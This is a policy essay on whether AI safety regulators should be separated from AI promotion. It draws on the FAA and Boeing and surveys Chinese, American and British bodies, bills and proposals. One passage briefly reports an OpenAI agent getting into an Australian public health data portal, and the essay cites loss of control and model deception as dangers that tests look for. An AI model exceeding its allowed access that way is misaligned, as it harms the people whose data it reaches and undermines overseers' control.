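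TC260's new working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May 2026 with over 350 representatives from more than 200 organizations and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). With so many organizations involved, disagreements over safety and growth may arise inside the committee as much as between CAC and MIIT.

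MIIT has also taken on more safety work. It led the 2025 regulation on ethics reviews of research, a subject the science ministry had handled earlier, and it is organizing trials of these reviews in several cities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reports a state-led project, apparently involving MIIT, to test models for problems such as data leaks and invented answers.

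MIIT's closeness to industry gives it access to the people who know how the products work. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* shows that MIIT officials attended the AI industry alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026 and that a former vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee. This closeness could also make MIIT's safety standards milder. There is no public record of how the drafts changed, so it is hard to say whether that has happened.

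### How separate are the two tasks?

On an organization chart, they are quite separate. CAC and MIIT have different heads and answer to different senior leaders, and CAC has real enforcement power. Below that level the tasks mix:

| Body | Promotion | Oversight | Leaders above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Little; its filing notices mention encouraging innovation | Binding AI rules; filing of services | Cai Qi |
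| MIIT | AI in industry; networks and computing | Standards; testing through its institutes; ethics reviews | Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier |
| NDRC | National plan for spreading AI; computing and data | Co-signs and coordinates rules | Vice Premiers He Lifeng and Ding Xuexiang; Premier Li Qiang |
| Science ministry | Research funding and strategy | Early ethics principles | Ding Xuexiang |

CAC has only a small role in promoting AI, so the multitask model gives no strong reason to expect it to neglect oversight. Its staff earn credit for keeping order online, so if they neglect anything, it is more likely to be risks that don't show up in what a chatbot says.

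Promoting AI and regulating it are far less separate in the Chinese state as a whole than the division among agencies suggests. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes the state as an investor in AI companies, a buyer of their products and their regulator. A strict decision by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can therefore cost another part of the state money.

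The leadership's policy shifts have also mattered more than how agencies divide the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The government regulated little and invested heavily until early 2020, then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. It loosened restrictions again to help the economy, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's success began a fourth period of faster adoption. CAC existed throughout, so having a separate regulator doesn't explain why control was tight in 2021 and looser in 2023.

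Elected ministers set the balance between AI development and safety in Britain too, but MPs could question them about it in public. In China, outsiders mostly learn that the balance has changed when a final rule is less strict than its draft.

### Rivalry or coordination?

Bartley argues that the Party's growing control over strategic technologies increasingly challenges the older view of Chinese policy as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and local governments bargain with one another and bend central policy to their own interests. Local governments and private companies now face pressure to align their AI work with national security goals.

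Sheehan's account has evidence for both views, though he warns that outsiders can only partly understand the internal politics. The contest over the safety institute looks like ordinary rivalry. So does the 2023 creation of the National Data Administration, a body under the NDRC that took some power over data from CAC. CAC had focused on regulating data, while the new body was meant to put data to economic use. Its first director came from CAC, perhaps as a compromise.

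The leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations, after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The government never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and Sheehan can't tell how well the coordination works.

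The two views can be reconciled. The agencies seem to compete over tasks, while the leadership sets the general direction. The 2023 rules fit this reading, since CAC kept its authority over chatbots but issued a milder text jointly with the planning agency. It is less clear that the leadership can settle technical questions, such as how to test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. Those questions could easily go unanswered because each agency regards them as another's job.

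A new AI law may force China to decide how to divide these responsibilities. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November that China still had no national law specifically on AI, a day after the NDRC promised at a briefing to speed one up. At the same briefing, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and said developers should disclose risks and incidents. Wang also offered companies transition periods and supervised trials to make compliance easier, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

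Notably, the NDRC, China's planning agency, made these announcements rather than CAC. If the law puts the NDRC or MIIT in charge of testing the most capable models, China will have moved towards a combined mandate. Giving the job to CAC would keep safety testing separate from AI promotion, but CAC has spent most of its time regulating political content.

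## How far does the aviation comparison apply to AI?

The aviation comparison explains well how a regulator comes to depend on the companies it oversees. It is a poor guide to whether a different mandate would make an AI body stricter, because most AI bodies can't forbid anything, and the strongest pressure to promote AI comes from heads of government, who can influence a safety body in any department.

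### What do AI writers take from the FAA?

People who cite the FAA in AI policy mostly want its powers and pay little attention to its mandate. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei doesn't mention that the FAA also had to promote aviation, or say whether the new regulator should have a similar duty.

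The website gentic.news relayed the objection that Anthropic had copied aviation's incident reporting but not its design certification, in which a manufacturer shows that an aircraft fails safely before it carries passengers. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic does want compulsory tests before release. But those tests would look for dangers in a finished model, whereas the FAA also judges how an aircraft is designed to prevent dangers.

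Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, also studied the FAA but reached a different conclusion. They found that the agency's existing powers generally cover AI in aircraft and air traffic control, though some procedures need updating. They inferred that existing regulators should govern AI in their own industries, at least for now, because it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry.

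In a 1996 law, Congress removed some of the FAA's promotion language but left a duty to encourage civil aeronautics. The FAA's *Safety*, a web page from 2013, still listed that duty among the agency's major roles. Some accounts of the law omit it, which makes the FAA look like proof that rewording a mandate works. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA’s air traffic control safety conflict* states that Congress removed the provision on promoting air commerce that year, and Flying's summary of the change also leaves out the remaining duty. The Air Current, an aviation publication, more accurately describes the FAA as still balancing the industry's advancement against safety.

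The Reason Foundation also points out that the FAA must promote commercial spaceflight as well as regulate it. Spaceflight may be a closer parallel to AI than airlines are, because it is a young industry that governments compete over.

### Reliance on the companies

The comparison is strongest on expertise. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan notes that the American government has weapons experts and classified intelligence, but lacks the model access, testing methods and talent that evaluations need. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party". Boeing had that kind of influence when the FAA decided which checks on the 737 MAX to keep.

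The comparison also applies to delegation. Amodei would let the government authorize private organizations to test models, and they should be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft. But Khan counts only about five frontier developers. If developers choose and pay their testers, a testing firm that upsets one of them could lose a fifth of its market. Khan thinks government testers might be faster as well as more independent.

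The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. It took over the final safety checks on new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and on the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It could do so because it had its own inspectors. An AI body that left all testing to private firms would have no staff to take over that testing.

Officials also tend to see both industries as national assets. In 2018 Congress told the transportation secretary to defend approvals of American aircraft abroad. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, the lawyer Zoë Baird (2026) wants Congress to act quickly on AI's dangers, but asks how government can do so "while maintaining America's lead in AI development".

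### Can the regulator say no?

A promotion duty can only soften decisions that a regulator has the power to make, and the FAA can make many. It certified the smallest 737 MAX in August 2026, and requirements that Congress added after the two crashes had greatly prolonged the process, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The FAA also limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month after a panel flew off one in January 2024.

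The EU and China can keep an AI model from the public, a power the American and British testers lack. As Khan points out, OpenAI's proposal would have required CAISI, the American tester, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI still could not have blocked them, and developers could have released a model if CAISI missed a deadline.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in October would give the government more power, though less than the comparison with the FAA suggests. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets the rules, and the FAA can act without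 showing a risk that severe. It limited Boeing's production after an accident in which nobody died.

A high threshold would make it harder for a president to block the models of a company he dislikes. In his essay, Amodei asks for protection against that kind of favoritism. But the threshold also puts the burden of proof on officials who know less about the model than its developer does.

### What counts as a safe model?

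Aircraft makers and regulators work from shared written standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on who should be responsible for harm from advanced AI, recommends one of these, DO-178C for aircraft software, as a model for documenting and checking AI. Shared standards also let a regulator check a company's work by repeating it. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the final safety checks in alternating weeks. By July 2026 both were reaching similar findings, and the FAA gave the job back to Boeing.

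AI testers can't compare their work so easily. UK AISI's tests of Fable 5 suggested that results depend heavily on who does the testing, so a clean result may reflect the testers' lack of skill rather than the model's safety. Khan says there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. Even the FAA was still developing ways to assure the safety of AI in aviation when it wrote its roadmap, and that is a narrower problem than judging a chatbot.

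This uncertainty means a promotion duty can do more harm, because an official who wants to help a developer can pick a mild test from several respectable ones. Anyone who saw Boeing's simulator result for the 737 MAX could compare it with the response time in federal guidance, but AI testers often have no such number to compare their results with.

### Learning from accidents

A plane crash is hard to miss. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on March 11, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026). *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* presents the industry's practice of investigating every accident as a lesson for AI, but acknowledges that waiting for accidents is a harmful way to learn.

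Good records don't guarantee that a regulator will act on them. Free Malaysia Today (2025) reported that the FAA had drawn harsh criticism for failing to address near misses. According to The Air Current, the NTSB asked the FAA in 2016 to count, among the benefits of requiring flight recorders, the safety improvements that only their data make possible. The FAA didn't attempt this for another six years, insisting that the requirement would still cost more than it was worth. The benefits of AI testing are similarly hard to count, since much of its value lies in finding dangers that nobody knew to look for.

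AI is starting to have an accident record. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public health system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But the developer often controls the computer logs that contain the evidence of such an intrusion. Investigators can also learn little from these incidents about engineered diseases, and waiting for a first case to investigate would be dangerous.

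Certifying AI models at release would also come too late to prevent some harm. An uncertified airliner carries no paying passengers, so it endangers few people. But an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as *Catastrophic Liability* warns and the intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

### Frightened customers

Airlines lose business when people are afraid to fly. Fortune (2026) described how the industry stopped using the word "safe" because it made passengers think of danger. An aviation security expert told the magazine that the decisive event was the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, which killed 270 people. Fortune's lesson for Amodei is that a company does better to keep quiet about fears of its own product. But avoiding a word doesn't make flying safer, so even in aviation some of the commercial pressure led to marketing rather than safety improvements.

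The commercial pressure is even weaker in AI, because the people harmed are often not the customers. Amodei writes that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and he rejects the idea that it needs better marketing. If he is right, public fear is more likely to change AI companies' behavior through elections than through lost sales.

### One product, many regulators

The same chatbot can give medical advice and write banking software. Corrigan and colleagues accept that some chatbots may not fit neatly under any existing agency. A health regulator and a bank regulator could each assume that someone else had checked whether the model helps people build weapons.

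Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a strong federal law could move catastrophic-risk testing and closely related work from the states to a federal regulator, while leaving the states their other powers over AI. That regulator would have a clearer task than the FAA, which handles everything from aircraft noise to air traffic control, but it would see only some of the ways a model can fail.

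### A race between states

Rivalry between states is the largest difference between aviation and AI. Boeing competes with Airbus, but the United States gains little from a lax regulator, because Boeing needs foreign buyers and foreign authorities can ground its planes, as several did with the 737 MAX before the FAA acted. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, also provides a loose international check. It audited American safety oversight in July 2024 with 790 questions, and its previous evaluation was in 2007. According to the FAA, the 2024 audit gave a score of 89.08% and found no significant safety concerns.

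AI has no comparable auditor, and governments may believe they have far more to lose by falling behind. In the same essay that calls for an FAA-style regulator, Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The two ideas are compatible if democracies stay well ahead, because a six-week test uses up about an eighth of a one-year lead but almost half of a three-month lead. Amodei wants democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries and coordinate their safety rules.

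A test before release would delay a developer's sales more than it would slow its country in a military race, because the developer can keep training its next model during the test. An official who cites China as a reason to skip the test may therefore be protecting market share more than national security. Rules on training, or on how companies use their models internally, would slow the race itself and would probably meet much stronger resistance.

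If a head of government wants above all to win, moving the safety office may change little. The law professor Gadinis (2026) makes a version of this argument about the United States in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Gadinis, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answering to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency for AI, and Senator John Thune wants an office that could block releases. Under either plan, the president could fire the official in charge at will.

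The law professor Cass Sunstein treats political pressure as a reason for more independence. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he favors a commission of about five members that is independent of the president, though he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to create one. The president could instead publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

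Gadinis and Sunstein both value independence, but Gadinis looks for it outside government, in a private standards board and auditors. Recent events support his doubts about agencies. The White House halted CAISI's reports on models although the center belonged to the Commerce Department. Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had separated from nuclear promotion 50 years earlier. But the Supreme Court's ruling doesn't bind other countries, so Britain or Japan could still protect the head of an AI regulator by law.

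A president also has no time for most of a testing body's decisions, such as which model to test first or whether a jailbreak that works one time in five belongs in the summary. The parent ministry's wishes probably affect these decisions more than the race with China does. Separation could therefore improve many small decisions even if it made no difference in a dispute over blocking a famous model.

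Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats could push a bill through after taking control of both chambers in January. Trump could veto the bill, and if Gadinis is right, he would also control any regulator it created.

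## How could the two tasks be separated, and at what cost?

American legislators have mostly discussed moving their AI testers to another office, but the testers' legal powers matter more than where they are housed. A testing body in a new ministry can still lose its director, its budget or its right to publish. A separate enforcement agency would change more, because it could act when a developer ignored a test result. But it would need experts who are already hard to find, and neither Britain nor the United States had created such an agency by early December 2026.

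The table runs roughly from the least separation to the most.

| Design | Guards best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One body that ranks safety first | Officials treating growth as an equal aim | Managers can still overrule their specialists |
| Separate units with their own heads and budgets | Promotion work taking staff from testing | One minister still controls both |
| A ministry without a growth task | A business minister protecting an industry | The new ministry has interests of its own |
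| A technical institute beside a separate enforcer | Test results that nobody acts on | Two bodies need the same experts |
| An industry-funded body under public supervision | Low public budgets | Developers may influence the rules |
| An independent accident investigator | A regulator judging its own approvals | It starts work after the harm |

### Ranking safety first

The smallest change is a legal clause that puts safety above growth, but some politicians don't want even that. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt a set of principles for AI and balance these principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

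Ranking the two aims matters when they conflict. Suppose an official at South Korea's science ministry orders a start-up to withdraw a medical chatbot that sometimes recommends dangerous doses. The Korean AI law treats promoting innovation and ensuring safety as equal purposes, so the start-up can argue that the order defeats the first. If the law ranked safety first, the start-up would have to argue that the chatbot wasn't dangerous.

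Ranking safety above promotion in law costs almost nothing and keeps all the experts together. But it helps only if managers respect the ranking, and the FAA's managers overruled their specialists even though the law put safety first. It would also do little at CAISSI, which makes no binding decisions, so the ranking would mostly affect which tests the staff did first.

### A separate unit in the same department

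A government can also keep both tasks in one department but give the testers their own head, budget and reporting line, and forbid the promotion staff to borrow testers. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill on the American center, could eventually lead to this arrangement. Its study of moving the center out of NIST would consider whether to make it a standalone agency within the Commerce Department and whether it needs more money and authority.

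The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reported that a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many top technical experts the center could hire.

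A statute would make it harder for a new administration to close the center. A standalone agency might also be able to publish without NIST's internal review, but it would be further from NIST's measurement scientists. The commerce secretary would still be in charge of both promotion and testing.

A unit described as independent may not be so in practice. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) called CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department while covering a request that its officials report informally to the White House.

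### Licensed auditors

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would take the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorize $100 million for it, and put it in charge of private auditors:

1. The center licenses independent organizations to audit frontier models.
2. Every frontier developer must have a licensed auditor.
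3. The auditor examines the developer's models and makes recommendations.
4. The developer decides whether to follow them.

The auditors would have an incentive to be lenient to keep their clients. The center could withdraw licenses from lenient auditors, but it would have to repeat some of their tests to identify them.

The fourth step is a serious weakness given what the draft offers developers in return. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. A developer could be freed from binding state rules and get an auditor whose advice it may ignore. Transformer reported that most Democrats found this override too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

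By mid-July the two sponsors had not introduced the draft and were trying to pass parts of it separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act had cleared its committee but still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

Democrats will then take over the majority, and the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress hopes they will pay more attention to consumer protection, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has already presented her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The AI Security and Innovation Act had support from both parties in committee, so its sponsors could plausibly revive it, but the override of state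 laws will probably be harder to bring back.

### Moving to another department

The Commerce Department's stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Some members of the House Science Committee have therefore considered moving the center to another department, according to Transformer's sources. If a test result threatens sales of an American model, a commerce secretary has more reason to want a milder report than a secretary with no growth task would.

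The lawmakers discussed three departments. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, knows about military uses, and the State Department knows about diplomacy.

None of these departments is neutral, though. The Energy Department's agreement makes it a partner of companies whose models the center would test. The department also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's development work, so putting a safety body there would be an odd way to apply the nuclear lesson. The War Department buys AI and has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so people might suspect bias whether it found that company's model safe or dangerous. The State Department would probably be tempted to use test results as leverage in negotiations.

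A move also wouldn't protect the center from the White House, which is outside the Commerce Department and still stopped the center's reports on models. It would also take time, and staff would wonder where they were going to work. The argument about Commerce's mission is sound, but it is a stronger reason to protect the center's head and the center's right to publish than to choose any particular department.

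### Testers beside an enforcer

A government can keep its technical institute as it is and give a different body the power to forbid and fine. The institute measures the danger, and the other body decides what to do about it. Developers can then talk fairly freely to testers who can't punish them, but they can't simply ignore the result.

In Britain, the strongest case for new powers is in "Guardrails for growth", which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on November 18. The committee wants to protect UK AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers and its access to talent. But it points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

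Suppose AISI finds that a new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital network, while the developer thinks its filters are good enough. At present the developer's view prevails. The committee believes that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to Parliament.

It made recommendations on ten gaps in British safeguards. Seven concern control over developers and their models:

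- legal power to get access to models
- independent checks of developers' safety claims
- controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company before release
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- power to restrict or halt deployment
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as putting a model's weights online

The other three gaps are the lack of agreed limits on acceptable harm, weak rules on liability and redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers. The committee also suggests giving developers a legal duty to prevent harm. This duty could cover dangers that nobody has listed in advance, but somebody would have to enforce it.

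Acting alone, Britain could achieve more with a power to stop releases than with a power to stop training. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, at least if the developer sells access to it, but it couldn't stop a training run in California. It also couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

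A separate enforcer seems a better choice than giving AISI the new powers. Giving them to AISI would save money and avoid arguments between two bodies, but a developer that has to explain a weakness to AISI's engineers would then be telling the people who might fine it. That would put at risk the voluntary cooperation the committee wants to protect.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new regulator in September, along with an AI bill, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. A regulator with that remit would deal with police cameras and hiring software as well as frontier models, and complaints about the first two could leave it little time for frontier models.

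Supporters of a regulator for the models themselves also argue that it would help business. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie proposes enforcing the promises companies have already made about testing and openness. He thinks one regulator of the underlying models could reduce the total burden of regulation. If a chatbot's maker fixes a fault once, a hospital, a bank and a school don't each have to work around it. This partly answers Lord Harper's objection, though the hospital would still need a health regulator to judge how it used the chatbot.

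### How did the British government respond?

Before the report appeared, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote in a September letter to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was more dismissive at that autumn's Labour Party conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because he thought copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain.

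Copyright is a poor substitute for a power to stop training. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but it can buy licenses instead. Those owners also have no reason to sue over a model's ability to design a virus.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a fuller answer on November 30, when Byrne raised the subject at the Liaison Committee, made up mostly of the chairs of other Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham wanted AI to stay under human control, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check their work, and AI to serve good ends. He suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne replied that these principles were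 similar to many in his committee's report.

The principles touch on some of the same issues as the ten gaps but do not provide the missing powers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, promised international standards and offered AISI's help with evaluating models, and Burnham asked companies to be transparent. The announcement included no AI regulator and no power to halt a release. Within a week, the business secretary rejected a British testing law.

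None of this was a formal reply to the committee. Governments are expected to reply to such reports within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January.

Experts placed inside the companies could see more than a report written for outsiders would show. But Boeing's representatives also worked inside the company they checked, and Boeing employed them. Government experts would have a different employer, which would make them more independent if the developer couldn't edit what they published. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe.

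### A self-regulator modeled on FINRA

American brokers must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the brokerage industry. FINRA can inspect and punish its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on this model.

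Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or deceive people. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

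杨's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* adds that independent technical experts would run the reviews, while industry would supply the money and computing power. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan. They may have expected mild rules, but developers also had a good reason to want a predictable process, even a fairly strict one, because Anthropic and OpenAI had just complained about abrupt government interventions in their releases.

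The White House was considering something similar, an independent regulator with input from industry, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, which would have the new body answer to the SEC. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

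An industry-funded body could pay well and wouldn't depend on Congress for its budget, an advantage given that the American center may get only $20 million a year. The danger is that the companies would be paying the body that judges them. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the public members can have conflicts of interest too.

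The article's three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST. They accept that a body like FINRA could work, but want to separate three functions and their funding:

| Function | Example | Industry money? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specifications | Deciding how much help with making a toxin is too much | None |
| Infrastructure | Building shared software and equipment for tests | Yes |
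| Evaluation | Running the tests on a particular model | Kept separate from the other two |

Keeping industry money out of the specifications makes sense because whoever defines "safe" can decide the result before testing begins. Suppose a model mustn't give a beginner more than two of the ten steps needed to make a toxin. If developers persuade the body to raise that limit to five, even an honest tester will pass models that would otherwise have failed. Shared test software is less risky because every evaluator can inspect it and point out its faults, though developers could still influence which dangers are easiest to test for.

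Someone else would have to pay for the specifications. If the government pays, a president who dislikes a strict limit could threaten the budget. SEC supervision wouldn't prevent this if Gadinis is right that nearly every federal agency now answers to the White House. A private endowment might be safer, but it would give a small group of donors a lot of influence over public safety.

The paper raises two more problems that FINRA doesn't have. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Allied governments would also hesitate to accept standards from an American body funded by industry. If they ran their own tests instead, developers would face several reviews of the same model.

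### An accident investigator

An AI accident investigator could work alongside any of these designs. It would need legal power to preserve computer logs and question staff, and the right to publish its findings, including mistakes by the regulator. Like the NTSB, it would have no approvals of its own to defend.

Recent proposals deal more with reporting accidents than with who should investigate them. Burnham and the Commons committee both want developers to report incidents. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill under which NIST would set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. A list of incidents is useful, but it may not show why one happened or whether officials had ignored a warning.

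The response to a November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shows what could be gained by separating the two tasks. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had made it possible, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an urgent investigation and asked the department to take forward an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government. The department knows its systems best, but it may not want to dwell on its own mistakes. An outside investigator would have less reason to protect it.

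Such an investigator would have to choose its cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Burnham. AI incidents, unlike airliner crashes, may be too common to investigate one by one. The investigator could take only those that caused serious harm or revealed a new kind of failure, and leave the rest to the police and the Centre.

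### What would separation cost?

The largest drawback of separating the tasks would probably be dividing a small pool of experts. If a new enforcer took ten of CAISSI's 30 or so staff, each body might be too small to cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. But an enforcer without its own experts would struggle to argue with a developer's engineers, so it would probably need a small technical team and an agreement to use the institute's laboratories.

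Private testing firms could relieve some of the shortage. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest that AISI help set requirements for such firms and that Britain's accreditation service certify those that meet them. They also want AISI to help British testing firms grow, and cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would require ministers to widen AISI's mandate.

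Helping to build up British testing firms would give AISI a promotion task, though a milder one than promoting AI developers, because testing firms can gain from strict rules that require more tests. AISI would still find it awkward to criticize a firm it had helped to build up, which is a good reason to leave certification to the accreditation service. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and say AISI should not lead the public sector's use of AI.

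The effect on access is harder to predict. An enforcer might make developers more guarded with the testers, even if the testers can't fine anyone. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the institute to pass on to the enforcer only dangers above a stated threshold, so that developers could discuss ordinary faults in confidence. If the threshold were unclear, developers would assume that anything they told a tester could be used against them.

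A British law also couldn't guarantee access to American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A legal duty to share the models would have forced developers to choose between the two governments or delay their British launch. Compulsory access is therefore more useful to the United States, where the companies are based, or to the EU, whose market is much larger than Britain's.

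Separation can slow decisions too. Suppose testers have 30 days before a release and find a serious danger on day 20. If the enforcer needs two weeks to check the finding and hear the developer, it will decide on day 34, four days after the model comes out. A longer review would delay every model, including the safe ones. Letting the enforcer order a short pause when testers report a danger above the threshold would delay fewer models. The pause would expire unless the enforcer confirmed the finding.

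A separate safety body can also be too weak to influence decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the AI Security and Innovation Act would let the American center do roughly what it does now, slightly better. Legal protection alone wouldn't make the White House read the center's reports. Funding helps, and so does access to the meetings where ministers decide. Burnham has announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue AI's opportunities while managing it safely. Giving AISI's head the right to attend, and to publish any warning the committee rejects, would cost very little.
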